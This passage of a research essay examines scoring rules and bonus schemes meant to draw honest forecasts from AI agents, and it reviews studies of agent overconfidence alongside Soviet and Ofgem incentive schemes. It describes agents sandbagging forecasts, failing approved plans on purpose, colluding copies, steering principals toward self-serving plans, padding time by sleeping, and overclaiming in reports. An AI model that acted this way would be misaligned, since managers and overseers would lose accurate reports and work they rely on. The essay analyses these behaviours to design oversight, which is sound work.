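Chen and colleagues prove that, to keep the forecaster honest, a decision market must give every option some chance of being chosen. The principal therefore sometimes takes a worse option on purpose, possibly even the worst one. In the ticket example, this lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. In the hospital, it would mean withholding effective care from one patient in 20.

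The manager could limit the worse plan to one week in a thousand, but the score for that week would then be multiplied by a thousand. If plan B succeeded after an honest forecast of 10%, the forecaster would lose 810 points, compared with less than one point in an ordinary week. Hudson notes that as the chance of choosing a worse plan shrinks, a developer needs more training data for the rare cases to have any effect.

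The principal must also be willing to carry out whichever option is randomly selected. Chen and colleagues point out that the principal needn't settle the exact chances in advance, as long as forecasters believe that every option has some chance of being selected. But few people would carry out a randomly selected plan that was forecast to end in disaster. If the forecaster expects the principal to back out, it can rule out any option by forecasting disaster for it.

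### Paying for the principal's result

The impossibility result covers only symmetric rules, so a principal can avoid it by rewarding good outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a forecaster who recommends an option and predicts its result. They show that every scoring rule that never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the principal's project. Each share pays in proportion to how much the principal values the outcome.

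If the principal gives the forecaster some shares, the forecaster will recommend the best option but has no reason to say how good it is. If the principal instead sells the shares at a rising price, the amount the forecaster buys also shows how good it thinks the option is. Suppose a full share pays one point if the team closes 100 tickets. The principal sells it in tiny fractions, and the price per share rises steadily from zero for the first fraction to one point for the last. A forecaster that believes the chance is 60% buys until the price reaches 0.6. It then owns 0.6 of a share, which is worth 0.36 on average and cost 0.18, so its expected profit is 0.18.

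In general, a forecaster who reports f pays f²/2 and receives f if the plan succeeds. An honest report of p earns p²/2 on average, which is 0.18 for plan A and 0.005 for plan B. The forecaster now wants the manager to take A. (Twice this payment equals one point for success minus the Brier loss, the combination that removed the incentive to fail when a lone forecaster could affect a single event.)

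#### What the payment can reveal

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can give the forecaster a positive reason to be honest only about which option is best and that option's expected utility. For a yes-or-no event, the expected utility determines the probability, so the manager learns the full forecast for the recommended plan. With more than two outcomes, different forecasts can have the same expected utility, so the forecaster can hide a good deal. Suppose the manager values each closed ticket equally, and the best plan is equally likely to close 50 or 150 tickets. The forecaster earns just as much by saying that the plan will close exactly 100.

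The manager can't fix this with a bonus for predicting the spread of outcomes, because the forecaster would then favour plans whose results are easy to predict. In one example, the best option leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another option always leads to the same bad outcome. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score always prefers to recommend the bad option.

Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy is safe if the principal knows the gaps in expected utility between the options. The forecaster's reward is the utility of the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus an accuracy score multiplied by a number smaller than any of those gaps. In the ticket example, the gap between A and B is 0.5, so the manager could multiply by 0.4. If the accuracy score is 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76, or 0.90 points, while one who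 calls A hopeless expects 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91, or 0.46.

The gap matters because the bonus can outweigh the difference in results if the multiplier is too large. Suppose there is also a plan C, slightly worse than A, which is certain to produce a partial success worth 0.55. With the same multiplier, the forecaster earns 0.95 if the manager takes C, so it will understate A's chances. Any multiplier below about 0.2 would keep A ahead in this example, but the manager doesn't know the probabilities in advance. The general guarantee requires a multiplier smaller than the gap, here 0.05, which leaves almost no reward for accuracy. The manager also has to know the gap before hearing the forecasts, though the forecasts are meant to reveal how good each plan is. Boeken and colleagues suggest that this assumption is reasonable when the choice is about a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a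 risky operation.

Neither scheme tests forecasts for the options that aren't chosen. If A is the best plan, the forecaster can give B any probability below 60% without lowering its score.

#### Measuring the principal's utility

Hudson objects that these schemes require the principal to specify their utility, which is often difficult. For example, a hospital that counts survival as success might pay for a treatment that leaves patients in constant pain. Hudson also objects that the schemes can fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or can report.

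Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule, the principal doesn't have to write down the value of every possible outcome in advance. It only has to judge the outcome that occurred, and a hospital can notice the pain at that point. But the judgement must be accurate, and the forecaster gains from any option that makes the principal overrate the result.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a way to keep a symmetric score and still take the best option every time. Two forecasters each give a probability for every option. The principal scores both on the option taken and gives each forecaster its own score minus the other's, so one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. For each option, the principal believes the more favourable of the two forecasts.

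An easily predictable option raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so subtracting one's score from the other's cancels the gain, and neither benefits from steering the principal toward that option. Once the option is fixed, each forecaster still does best by being honest about it, because it cannot affect its rival's score.

The table applies this to plans A and B. Each score is the rival's expected Brier loss minus the forecaster's own.

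| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Plan taken | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A 60%, B 10% | A | 0 and 0 |
| A 0%, B 10% | A 60%, B 10% | A | −0.36 and +0.36 |
| A 0%, B 10% | A 0%, B 10% | B | 0 and 0 |
| A 60%, B 90% | A 60%, B 10% | B | −0.64 and +0.64 |

A forecaster who says option A has no chance of success while its rival is honest loses 0.36 points, because the manager believes the rival and tests A. If both say A has no chance, neither loses points, but either could gain 0.36 by changing its forecast to 60%. A forecaster who overstates option B's chances causes the manager to choose B and loses points for the error. If both overstate B's chances, either can gain points by correcting its own forecast, because the manager will still choose B.

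Hudson's proof follows the same steps. In an equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, both must expect a score of zero. If either forecaster made a worse option look better than the best one, or understated the best one, one of them could score above zero by being honest. So in every equilibrium the principal takes the best option and both forecasts for it are correct. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, and concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

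The principal can also average the two forecasts if the principal's preferences follow the usual rules for weighing risks. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best option.

#### Options not taken

Being honest about the other options neither helps nor hurts a forecaster in this contest. Hudson shows that a very large error is risky, because the rival can exaggerate the same option's chances just enough to get it chosen and still score better. How much this risk discourages errors depends on how close the options are. Plan B is so much worse than A that either forecaster can safely give it anything from 0% to just under 60%. If B had a 50% chance, a forecast of 30% would be unsafe, because the rival could say 61%, have B chosen, and win by nearly 0.03 points.

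A principal who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose among the options at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the principal can leave out any option they would refuse to take if they knew the truth. The principal can also take an option on which the two forecasters disagree whenever there is one. In theory, this makes both forecasters honest about every option, but only if they know the exact probabilities. If they make even slight errors, they will disagree about some option, and the principal will end up with an option chosen without regard to the principal's preferences.

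The contest also makes it practical to define options in detail. The principal can split a thousand plans into two halves, ask for forecasts of what would happen if it chose from each half, and keep the better half. Repeating this about ten times leaves a single plan.

#### Experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true outcome probabilities, and a simulated principal with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. The training deliberately included the incentive to mislead by accounting for each forecast's effect on the principal's choice.

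The forecasters trained without a rival became the most accurate about the action the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the principal's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to mislead. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed more of this behaviour, and did so faster, than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice.

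The simulated principal gave every action some chance of being chosen, which is easier than the case in the proof, where the principal always takes the best option. But Hudson found no major change when only the better half of the actions could be chosen. The experiments show that the score can work in training, at least for small networks in a simple setting. They provide little evidence about language models that forecast real events.

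#### Unequal knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the second forecaster knows nothing and gives each plan 50%, and the manager averages the forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the manager takes A and the first forecaster's expected score is 0.25 − 0.24, or 0.01. If it falsely gives A a 0% chance, the averages are 25% for A and 30% for B, so the manager takes B and the first forecaster's expected score is 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16. The second forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 on either plan, so comparing the two forecasters' losses doesn't remove the first forecaster's incentive to steer the manager towards the plan on which its own expected loss is lower.

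Oesterheld and Conitzer's results suggest that this weakness is hard to remove. They show that when forecasters may hold any private information, a scheme that reliably finds the best option can't let any of them profit from the project's failure. In Hudson's contest, a forecaster that gives a lower probability than its rival profits from failure. When both forecasters know the same things, this doesn't happen in equilibrium, because they give the same probability for the option taken.

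A developer can make the forecasters' knowledge more equal by using two copies of one model. Hudson considers the problem less worrying in that case, and the experiments in which the two forecasts differed slightly did not produce dishonesty. But copies may collude more easily. The third row of the table shows that two forecasters who both call A hopeless score exactly as well as two honest ones. If they had another reason to prefer B, they could agree on the lie without lowering their scores, though each would have an incentive to break the agreement.

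Identical copies also always score zero against each other, whether their forecasts are true or false, so a developer would learn nothing by keeping the copies with the highest scores. Hudson avoids this by treating the rival's forecast as fixed when adjusting the model, so training still rewards the model for forecasting better than its rival.

### When the forecaster proposes and carries out the plans

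An AI agent might propose several plans, forecast the result of each, and carry out the one its principal approves. These conditional forecasts don't meet the condition set by Boeken and colleagues, because a forecast can still affect the outcome after the choice, through the agent's own work. For example, an agent with a stake in its forecast for plan A can change how well it carries out that plan.

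Suppose the ticket agent can make any plan fail. If the manager scores it only on accuracy, it can forecast 0% for both plans, fail at whichever one the manager approves, and have no loss. It doesn't help if the manager chooses at random, because the agent can fail at either plan. A zero-sum contest with an outside forecaster can make the problem worse. If the outsider gives A 60% and the agent gives it 0%, the manager takes A, the agent makes it fail, and the agent wins by 0.36 points, whereas it would have gained nothing by working honestly. The contest is therefore better suited to forecasters who don't carry out the plans themselves.

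Rewarding the agent for results works better. An agent that has bought 0.6 of a share gains 0.6 points if the approved plan succeeds, so it has a reason to carry the plan out well. The scheme that adds a small accuracy bonus also gives it a reason to do so. With a multiplier of 0.4, the agent gains at least 0.6 points from success, whatever it forecast, so it can't profit from failing on purpose. In both schemes, the reward must be worth more to the agent than whatever it saves by working less.

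An agent that writes the list of plans can also mislead without making a false forecast. Under an accuracy score, it could leave out A and propose B alongside something even worse. Every forecast would be honest, and the agent's expected loss would still be 0.09. If the manager sold the agent shares instead, leaving out A would reduce its expected profit from 0.18 to 0.005.

The agent may prefer a plan for its own reasons. If B saves computing time worth 0.3 points to the agent, B is worth 0.305 in total and A only 0.18, so the agent will again steer the manager towards B. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier proposed compensating forecasters for what they lose when the decision-maker makes a choice they dislike. Giving the agent 0.3 points whenever the manager approves A would restore its preference for A, but the manager would have to know how much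 the saved time is worth to the agent. Chen and colleagues also point out that in Boutilier's model the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. The model would suit a forecast of how many tickets customers will send, but not of how well a plan will work.

Even an agent paid for results has no reason to forecast carefully for plans it expects the manager to reject. Suppose the manager approves A and the refund system breaks down on Tuesday. The agent could have given B any forecast below 60% on Monday, so before switching to B, the manager should ask for a new forecast and make the agent's pay depend on B's result.

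## How AI agents forecast their own results

The ticket agent in the earlier examples has a good private estimate of what it can do, and the only doubt is whether it will report that estimate. Real agents estimate their own abilities much less accurately. When researchers ask them to predict their success and nothing depends on the answer, they usually forecast far more success than they achieve, which is the opposite of sandbagging.

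### Forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must change a real codebase and automatic tests check the result. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished code. The copy that forecast in advance could read the codebase but not run or change anything.

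| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before starting | Average estimate for finished code | Same, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The agents' average forecasts were all too high, and asking them to look for bugs narrowed the gap between forecasts and actual results but didn't close it. The advance forecasts had Brier losses of 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. Answering 50% every time would have given a lower loss, 0.25.

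The forecasts were also poor at separating easy tasks from hard ones. When comparing a task GPT solved with one it failed, its advance forecast was higher for the solved task 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, all three results could be due to chance.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but did not become more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

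*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, in simulated money. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated chance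 of success stayed above 50%. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities were wrong but did reflect whatever guides the models' choices.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

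These models are all about a year old or more, and newer ones solve many more programming tasks. That alone could make overconfidence appear to shrink. If a model always forecasts a 75% chance of success, raising its actual success rate from 22% to 75% would take it from badly overconfident to perfectly calibrated without making it any better at predicting which tasks it will solve.

The gap between forecasts and results returns on harder tasks. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it resolved nine, or 10.3%.

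Part of that gap comes from how the list was made, because a model that picks problems by its own forecasts will tend to pick those it has overrated. A random sample of conjectures might show a smaller error. The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

### Forecasts of cost and time

Agents also tend to underestimate their costs. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each of 500 programming tasks, after letting them inspect the code. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Some error is unavoidable,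 because token use can differ by a factor of up to 30 between two runs of the same agent on the same task. But random variation alone would not make nearly all the forecasts too low.

Agents can underestimate the cost of a task even after they have started it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a spending limit, then replayed each recording to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible within the budget. The researchers tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, programming tasks and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

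The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

AI agents tend to be pessimistic about how long their work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly expected tasks to take longer than they did. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports estimates four to seven times too long, with models often predicting minutes for work that takes them seconds. If a manager set a deadline from such a forecast, the agent would have an easy target even if it had not tried to get one.

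### Why the errors lean one way

Training that rewards an agent only for solving tasks does not correct inflated forecasts. This explains why forecasting errors persist, but not why most of them are optimistic. Training on people's ratings could explain the optimism if raters prefer confident answers, though none of these experiments tested that.

Poor self-knowledge alone doesn't explain the errors well either, since an agent that merely knew little about itself should err in both directions. A more specific explanation fits better, which is that the agent may be judging how the task looks instead of how it usually performs. A plausible plan leaves out the wrong turns, so it suggests that the agent will succeed with little effort. The time estimates also fit this explanation, because most writing about how long work takes describes people doing it.

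A lack of information about past results can't fully explain the forecasting errors. The models in the contract experiment had information showing that they failed about half the time, yet they still forecast better than even odds of success. Lin and colleagues found that training can easily remove some of the error. A small model's accuracy at judging whether the puzzle was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on worked examples. But even after further training, its cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

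The agents may also forecast carelessly because nothing depends on the forecast. The contract experiment doesn't settle this, since the money depended on which contracts a model accepted and completed, and never on the probability it stated. (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained to make such forecasts.)

### Why overconfidence is not evidence of honesty

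These experiments compare agents' forecasts with their actual results, not with what the agents expected. An agent sandbags when it forecasts a worse result than it expects, so the optimism in these forecasts doesn't show that the agents are unlikely to sandbag.

Suppose the ticket agent expects to close 120 tickets, forecasts 110 and closes 100. The manager sees a forecast that was 10 too high and correctly concludes that the agent is overconfident. But the agent also forecast 10 fewer tickets than it expected to close. If the reward is tickets closed minus the forecast, this understatement improved its score from −20 to −10.

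Training on that reward would at first make the agent look better, because its reports would pass through 100 as they fell. A developer who measured accuracy at that point would find the agent well calibrated. A low forecast doesn't prove sandbagging either, since Claude's late estimates fell below its true success rate when it had nothing to gain from a low number.

Overconfidence makes one kind of manipulation harder. Barkan and colleagues point out that an overconfident model aiming for a test score below its true ability would undershoot. Suppose a model expects to solve 80% of the questions it attempts but really solves 50%. To score 40%, it would answer half the questions honestly and get the rest wrong on purpose, but its score would be 25%. This protects the principal only when the agent can't see its results as it works. The ticket agent, for example, can count the tickets it has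 closed and stop when it reaches its target.

### How agents respond to targets

Telling an agent about a limit may have little effect. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran 5,835 trials in which small open models repaired faulty programs, sometimes under a token cap. In the main comparison, the cap allowed roughly two attempts. Some agents were told the cap, while others with the same cap received an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo.

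| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% |
| Cap, nothing said | 53.5% |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, announced | 57.9% |

Compared with a placebo group given an irrelevant sentence, announcing the cap lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the placebo group, the announcement would have appeared to raise the success rate by 4.4 points. Under a tighter cap, the announcement lowered the rate by 4.2 points.

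A token cap limits usage but doesn't reward any particular result, so this is weak evidence of how agents would treat a performance target. The agents may also have been unable to use the information, because models predict their own token use badly.

An agent can follow a requested duration more easily if it can check a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to keep working on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent seemed to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep. This resembles steering, since the agent matched the requested time without doing more of the work that the time was supposed to measure. However, the instruction asked for a full period of work, so the agent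 had some reason to wait.

It is also unclear whether agents respond to rewards that are only described in their instructions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports 240 runs on short tasks with automatic checks, in which motivational wording did not lead models to claim more than they had done. But *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found frequent overclaiming on longer tasks. Agents reviewing a set of files failed to read all of them in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews ended in a misleading report. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested whether a stated payoff changes what a model reports about an image, and found some evidence of misreporting beyond honest misreading, mainly in one small model.

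### Models under pressure to misreport

Language models often stick to the truth more than people do when someone else wants a different answer. *On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) puts people and models in the position of a chief financial officer whose company has been reporting with a known bias. Investors already correct for the bias, so switching to unbiased reports might mislead them for a while.

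The models favored truthful reporting more strongly than the human participants did, and gave less weight to competing ethical considerations. They also responded more consistently to ethical guidance from the institution, while people became more indecisive under pressure from management. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found a similar contrast in financial advice. When investors pressed them about high-risk schemes, human advisers suppressed fraud warnings in 16% to 26% of cases, while seven AI models almost never did.

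Neither experiment rewarded the model for misreporting. The finance chief was also choosing a reporting policy, and the truthful option is easier to identify in that choice than in a forecast.

In an older supply-chain experiment, a manufacturer privately learns a demand forecast and sends a message to a supplier, who decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer gains from extra capacity, so it has a reason to exaggerate. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated this experiment with language models as the players. When the private forecast rose by 100 units, the forecast that the manufacturer reported rose by about 96 units for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by only 39 for GPT-4.

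The high figure for Llama doesn't prove it was honest, because a manufacturer that added 50 units to every forecast would score a perfect 100 on this measure. The manufacturer was also forecasting market demand, which it couldn't change by working harder, and its forecast never became a target.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used a language model's own forecast as the target for its work. Researchers have run many such experiments on people, and the tools to run them on agents already exist. An experimenter could give agents batches of 100 programming tasks, ask them to forecast how many they will solve in each batch, and randomly assign the batches to four groups.

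| Group | What the agent learns about its forecast | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Nobody will use it | Tasks solved |
| Fixed target | It won't affect the target, which is 50 | Tasks solved minus 50 |
| Own target | It becomes the target | Tasks solved minus the forecast |
| Competition | A high forecast wins extra computing time | Tasks solved |

If agents sandbag, their forecasts should be lower in the own-target group than in the fixed-target group. Both groups read about a target, so the comparison isolates the effect of being able to set it. Forecasts should be higher in the competition group than in the record-only group if agents overstate to win resources. The instructions should be equally long in every group, because Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 points. Random assignment should make baseline overconfidence about equal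 across the groups, so it would not bias the comparisons.

The first stage would use existing models and change only their instructions, to show what habits earlier training has left. In the second stage, the experimenter would train a separate copy of one model on each group's score and ask for forecasts at regular intervals. Some questions should state that nobody will use the answer. If an agent's forecasts stay low on those questions too, it has learned to give low numbers out of habit or can no longer judge its own abilities accurately, rather than learning to lower its forecasts only when someone will use them.

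Another group of agents could score 1 for meeting their own forecasts and 0 for missing them. If they solved fewer tasks than the record-only group, they would be holding back work as well as understating their forecasts.

Enough training on the own-target score would probably lower any model's forecasts, so it is more useful to measure how much training this takes, and whether it takes more for a model that starts with a strong habit of honest reporting.

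## Bonus schemes that pay for an honest forecast and a good result

If a manager wants to know whether the ticket agent will close 100 tickets, selling the agent shares in its own success can reward both honesty and effort. But managers often want to know how many tickets to expect. A flat rate per ticket, which Jensen recommends, gives the agent no reason to estimate that number carefully, and scoring the agent on accuracy encourages it to stop early.

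In 1971 the Soviet Union began introducing a bonus meant to get both ambitious plans and full effort from factory managers. Weitzman worked out what the bonus rewards in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). He thought that paying for output alone, without targets, might suit only an economy that didn't need planning. A factory that makes parts for other factories has to tell them in advance roughly how many it will deliver, because a shortage can be a disaster and an unexpected surplus is nearly worthless.

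### The formula

The agent names a target, t, and then produces an outcome, y. It earns b points for each unit in the target, plus a points for each unit above it or minus c points for each unit below it:

pay = bt + a(y − t) if y is at least t,

pay = bt − c(t − y) if y is less than t.

The rates must satisfy 0 < a < b < c. The agent then earns more for closing a ticket it promised than for closing one it didn't promise, and it loses more for failing to close a promised ticket than it gained by promising it.

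Suppose the support manager sets b = 1, a = 0.6 and c = 1.6, and the agent is certain it can close 100 tickets.

| Target the agent names | Pay for closing 100 |
|---|---|
| 80 | 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120 − 1.6 × 20 = 88 |

Rearranging the formula shows why an honest forecast earns the largest bonus. In effect, the agent earns b for every unit it produces and loses b − a for each unit by which its forecast was too low, or c − b for each unit by which it was too high. Here the agent earns one point per ticket closed and loses 0.4 for each ticket by which its forecast was too low, or 0.6 for each by which it was too high.

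Closing more tickets also increases the agent's bonus. If it forecast 80 and has closed 80, closing one more earns it a point and adds 0.4 to its fine, for a net gain of 0.6.

The agent may still stop at its target if closing tickets takes too much computing time. Suppose each ticket uses computing time worth 0.8 points to the agent. It will promise and close the tickets it can count on, because those earn a full point each. But if the week turns out easier than expected, it will leave the extra tickets open, because a ticket it didn't promise earns only 0.6 points.

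### Which number the agent reports

An agent that is unsure how many tickets it will close has to weigh the two fines against each other. Let q be the probability that the outcome falls below the target. Raising the target by one ticket gains the agent b − a if it reaches the new target and costs it c − b if it doesn't. The agent does best where these balance:

(1 − q)(b − a) = q(c − b), so q = (b − a)/(c − a).

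With the manager's rates, q is 0.4/1, or 40%. The agent therefore reports its 40th percentile, the number it expects to fall short of in 40% of weeks. If the weekly count follows a bell curve centred on 100 and differs from 100 by eight tickets on average, that number is between 97 and 98.

To get the median instead, the manager should space the rates evenly, for example by lowering c to 1.4. Soviet instructions required c to be at least 30% above b and a to be at least 30% below b. A planner who used exactly 30% for both would also have got the median.

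The manager can use the same formula to ask for a commitment. Raising c to 4.6 makes q 10%, so the agent names a number it expects to reach in nine weeks out of ten. Weitzman recommends basing b on what a promised unit is worth to the principal, a on what an unexpected unit is worth, and c on the harm done by a shortfall. He saw no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

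None of these settings reliably gives the average. Suppose the agent closes 100 tickets in most weeks, but in one week out of ten the software fails and it closes only 20. The median is 100, but the average is 92, and the manager needs the average to plan a year's staffing.

A manager who wants a forecast of the average number of tickets can offer a scheme in which a higher forecast brings both a higher rate per ticket and a larger fee. Suppose a forecast of t earns t/100 points per ticket, minus a fee of t²/200. An agent that expects 100 tickets on average earns 50 points by forecasting 100, and 48 by forecasting either 80 or 120. For any given forecast, each extra ticket adds the same amount to the agent's pay, so the best forecast depends only on the average it expects. *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (Osband and Reichelstein, 1985) gives a general theory of payments that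 draw out what an agent knows.

### Soviet factories and IBM salesmen

In the Soviet version, planners first gave each enterprise a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus rose or fell by b for each unit. The planners were supposed to fix the tentative targets and the rates for all five years of a plan.

The scheme was mandatory when Weitzman wrote, but some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding or applying it. Soviet press reports also suggested that planners were unsure how strictly to apply the formula after unforeseen events. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice.

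He also warned that the ratchet effect would remain, although fixing the terms for five years should weaken it. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977), Snowberger began the analysis of how a firm would respond if planners raised its tentative target after a good year. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet effect.

Gonik proposed a similar bonus for salesmen at IBM, put it into practice, and published an account of it in 1978. Fangruo Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, calls it perhaps the best-known way to make salespeople both disclose what they know about the market and work hard.

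Companies also use sales forecasts to decide how much to make and keep in stock. Scheele observes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that these forecasts are often systematically too high, and that incentive systems can be one reason. A salesperson who loses sales when stock runs out has an incentive to forecast high, so a bonus for honest forecasting has to outweigh that incentive.

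### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

The most detailed record of such a scheme comes from Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks. The network companies are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend over several years. A company that spends less keeps part of the difference, and customers get the rest. This gives it a reason to save money, but also to exaggerate its expected costs beforehand.

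From the mid-2000s Ofgem used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive to discourage companies from exaggerating their spending forecasts. *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a Competition and Markets Authority ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, explains how it worked for local electricity networks. Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own benchmark for efficient spending, then set the company's allowance at three-quarters of the benchmark plus a quarter of the forecast. A company with a higher forecast could keep a smaller share of any savings and received a smaller upfront reward.

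The table shows the results for a company that expects to spend £100m and does so, when Ofgem's benchmark is also £100m.

| Forecast (£m) | Share of savings kept | Gain or loss against the allowance (£m) | Upfront reward or penalty (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
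| 130 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

The upfront payment makes the honest forecast pay the most. Without it, the company would do best in this table by forecasting £130m. The company also has a reason to economise, because after forecasting £100m it keeps £0.6m of every £1m it saves. As with the ticket agent's menu, the payment for any given forecast changes in a straight line with the actual result, so the scheme rewards a company for reporting the average spending it expects.

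#### What happened to the forecasts

Companies still forecast more than they spent. Ofgem's 2018 workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions*, show forecasts as much as 23% above expected actual costs in some groups of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect real efficiencies, which the scheme was also meant to encourage.

The menu may have had some effect. In the appeal, the electricity companies pointed out that some of them cut a total of £743m from their proposed spending when they resubmitted plans that Ofgem did not accept the first time. But Ofgem was also comparing the companies' costs with one another, so the cut doesn't show how much the menu contributed.

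One weakness was that companies lost little by exaggerating their forecasts. Under the terms for gas distribution, a company that spent £85m after forecasting £105m earned £12.1m, only £0.3m less than if it had forecast £85m. Ofgem considered a stronger menu that would have raised the difference to £2m. However, Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), a consultation document, proposed dropping the scheme because the scheme's basic assumptions did not hold.

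#### Why Ofgem dropped it

The most important assumption was that a company could not influence the benchmark. But Ofgem set the benchmark partly from the companies' own figures, so a company might expect to raise it by submitting a high forecast.

Suppose a company expects to spend £95m, and an honest forecast would lead Ofgem to set its benchmark at £95m too. The company would then earn £1.6m. If it instead forecasts £105m and this persuades Ofgem to raise the benchmark to £100m, it earns £4.5m under the same menu. The formula still rewards honesty for any fixed benchmark, but the company gains more by getting the benchmark raised.

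Ofgem also doubted that companies were neutral about risk. A company that dislikes overspending may accept a smaller expected reward in return for a larger allowance. Weitzman had found the same tendency in his model, in which cautious managers name lower output targets.

The scheme was also hard to explain inside companies, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies based the pay of employees who prepared forecasts on its incentives. Some companies said the scheme would have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their plans. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2019) confirmed the end of the scheme in its existing form and said that publishing the details earlier would not have fixed the underlying problems.

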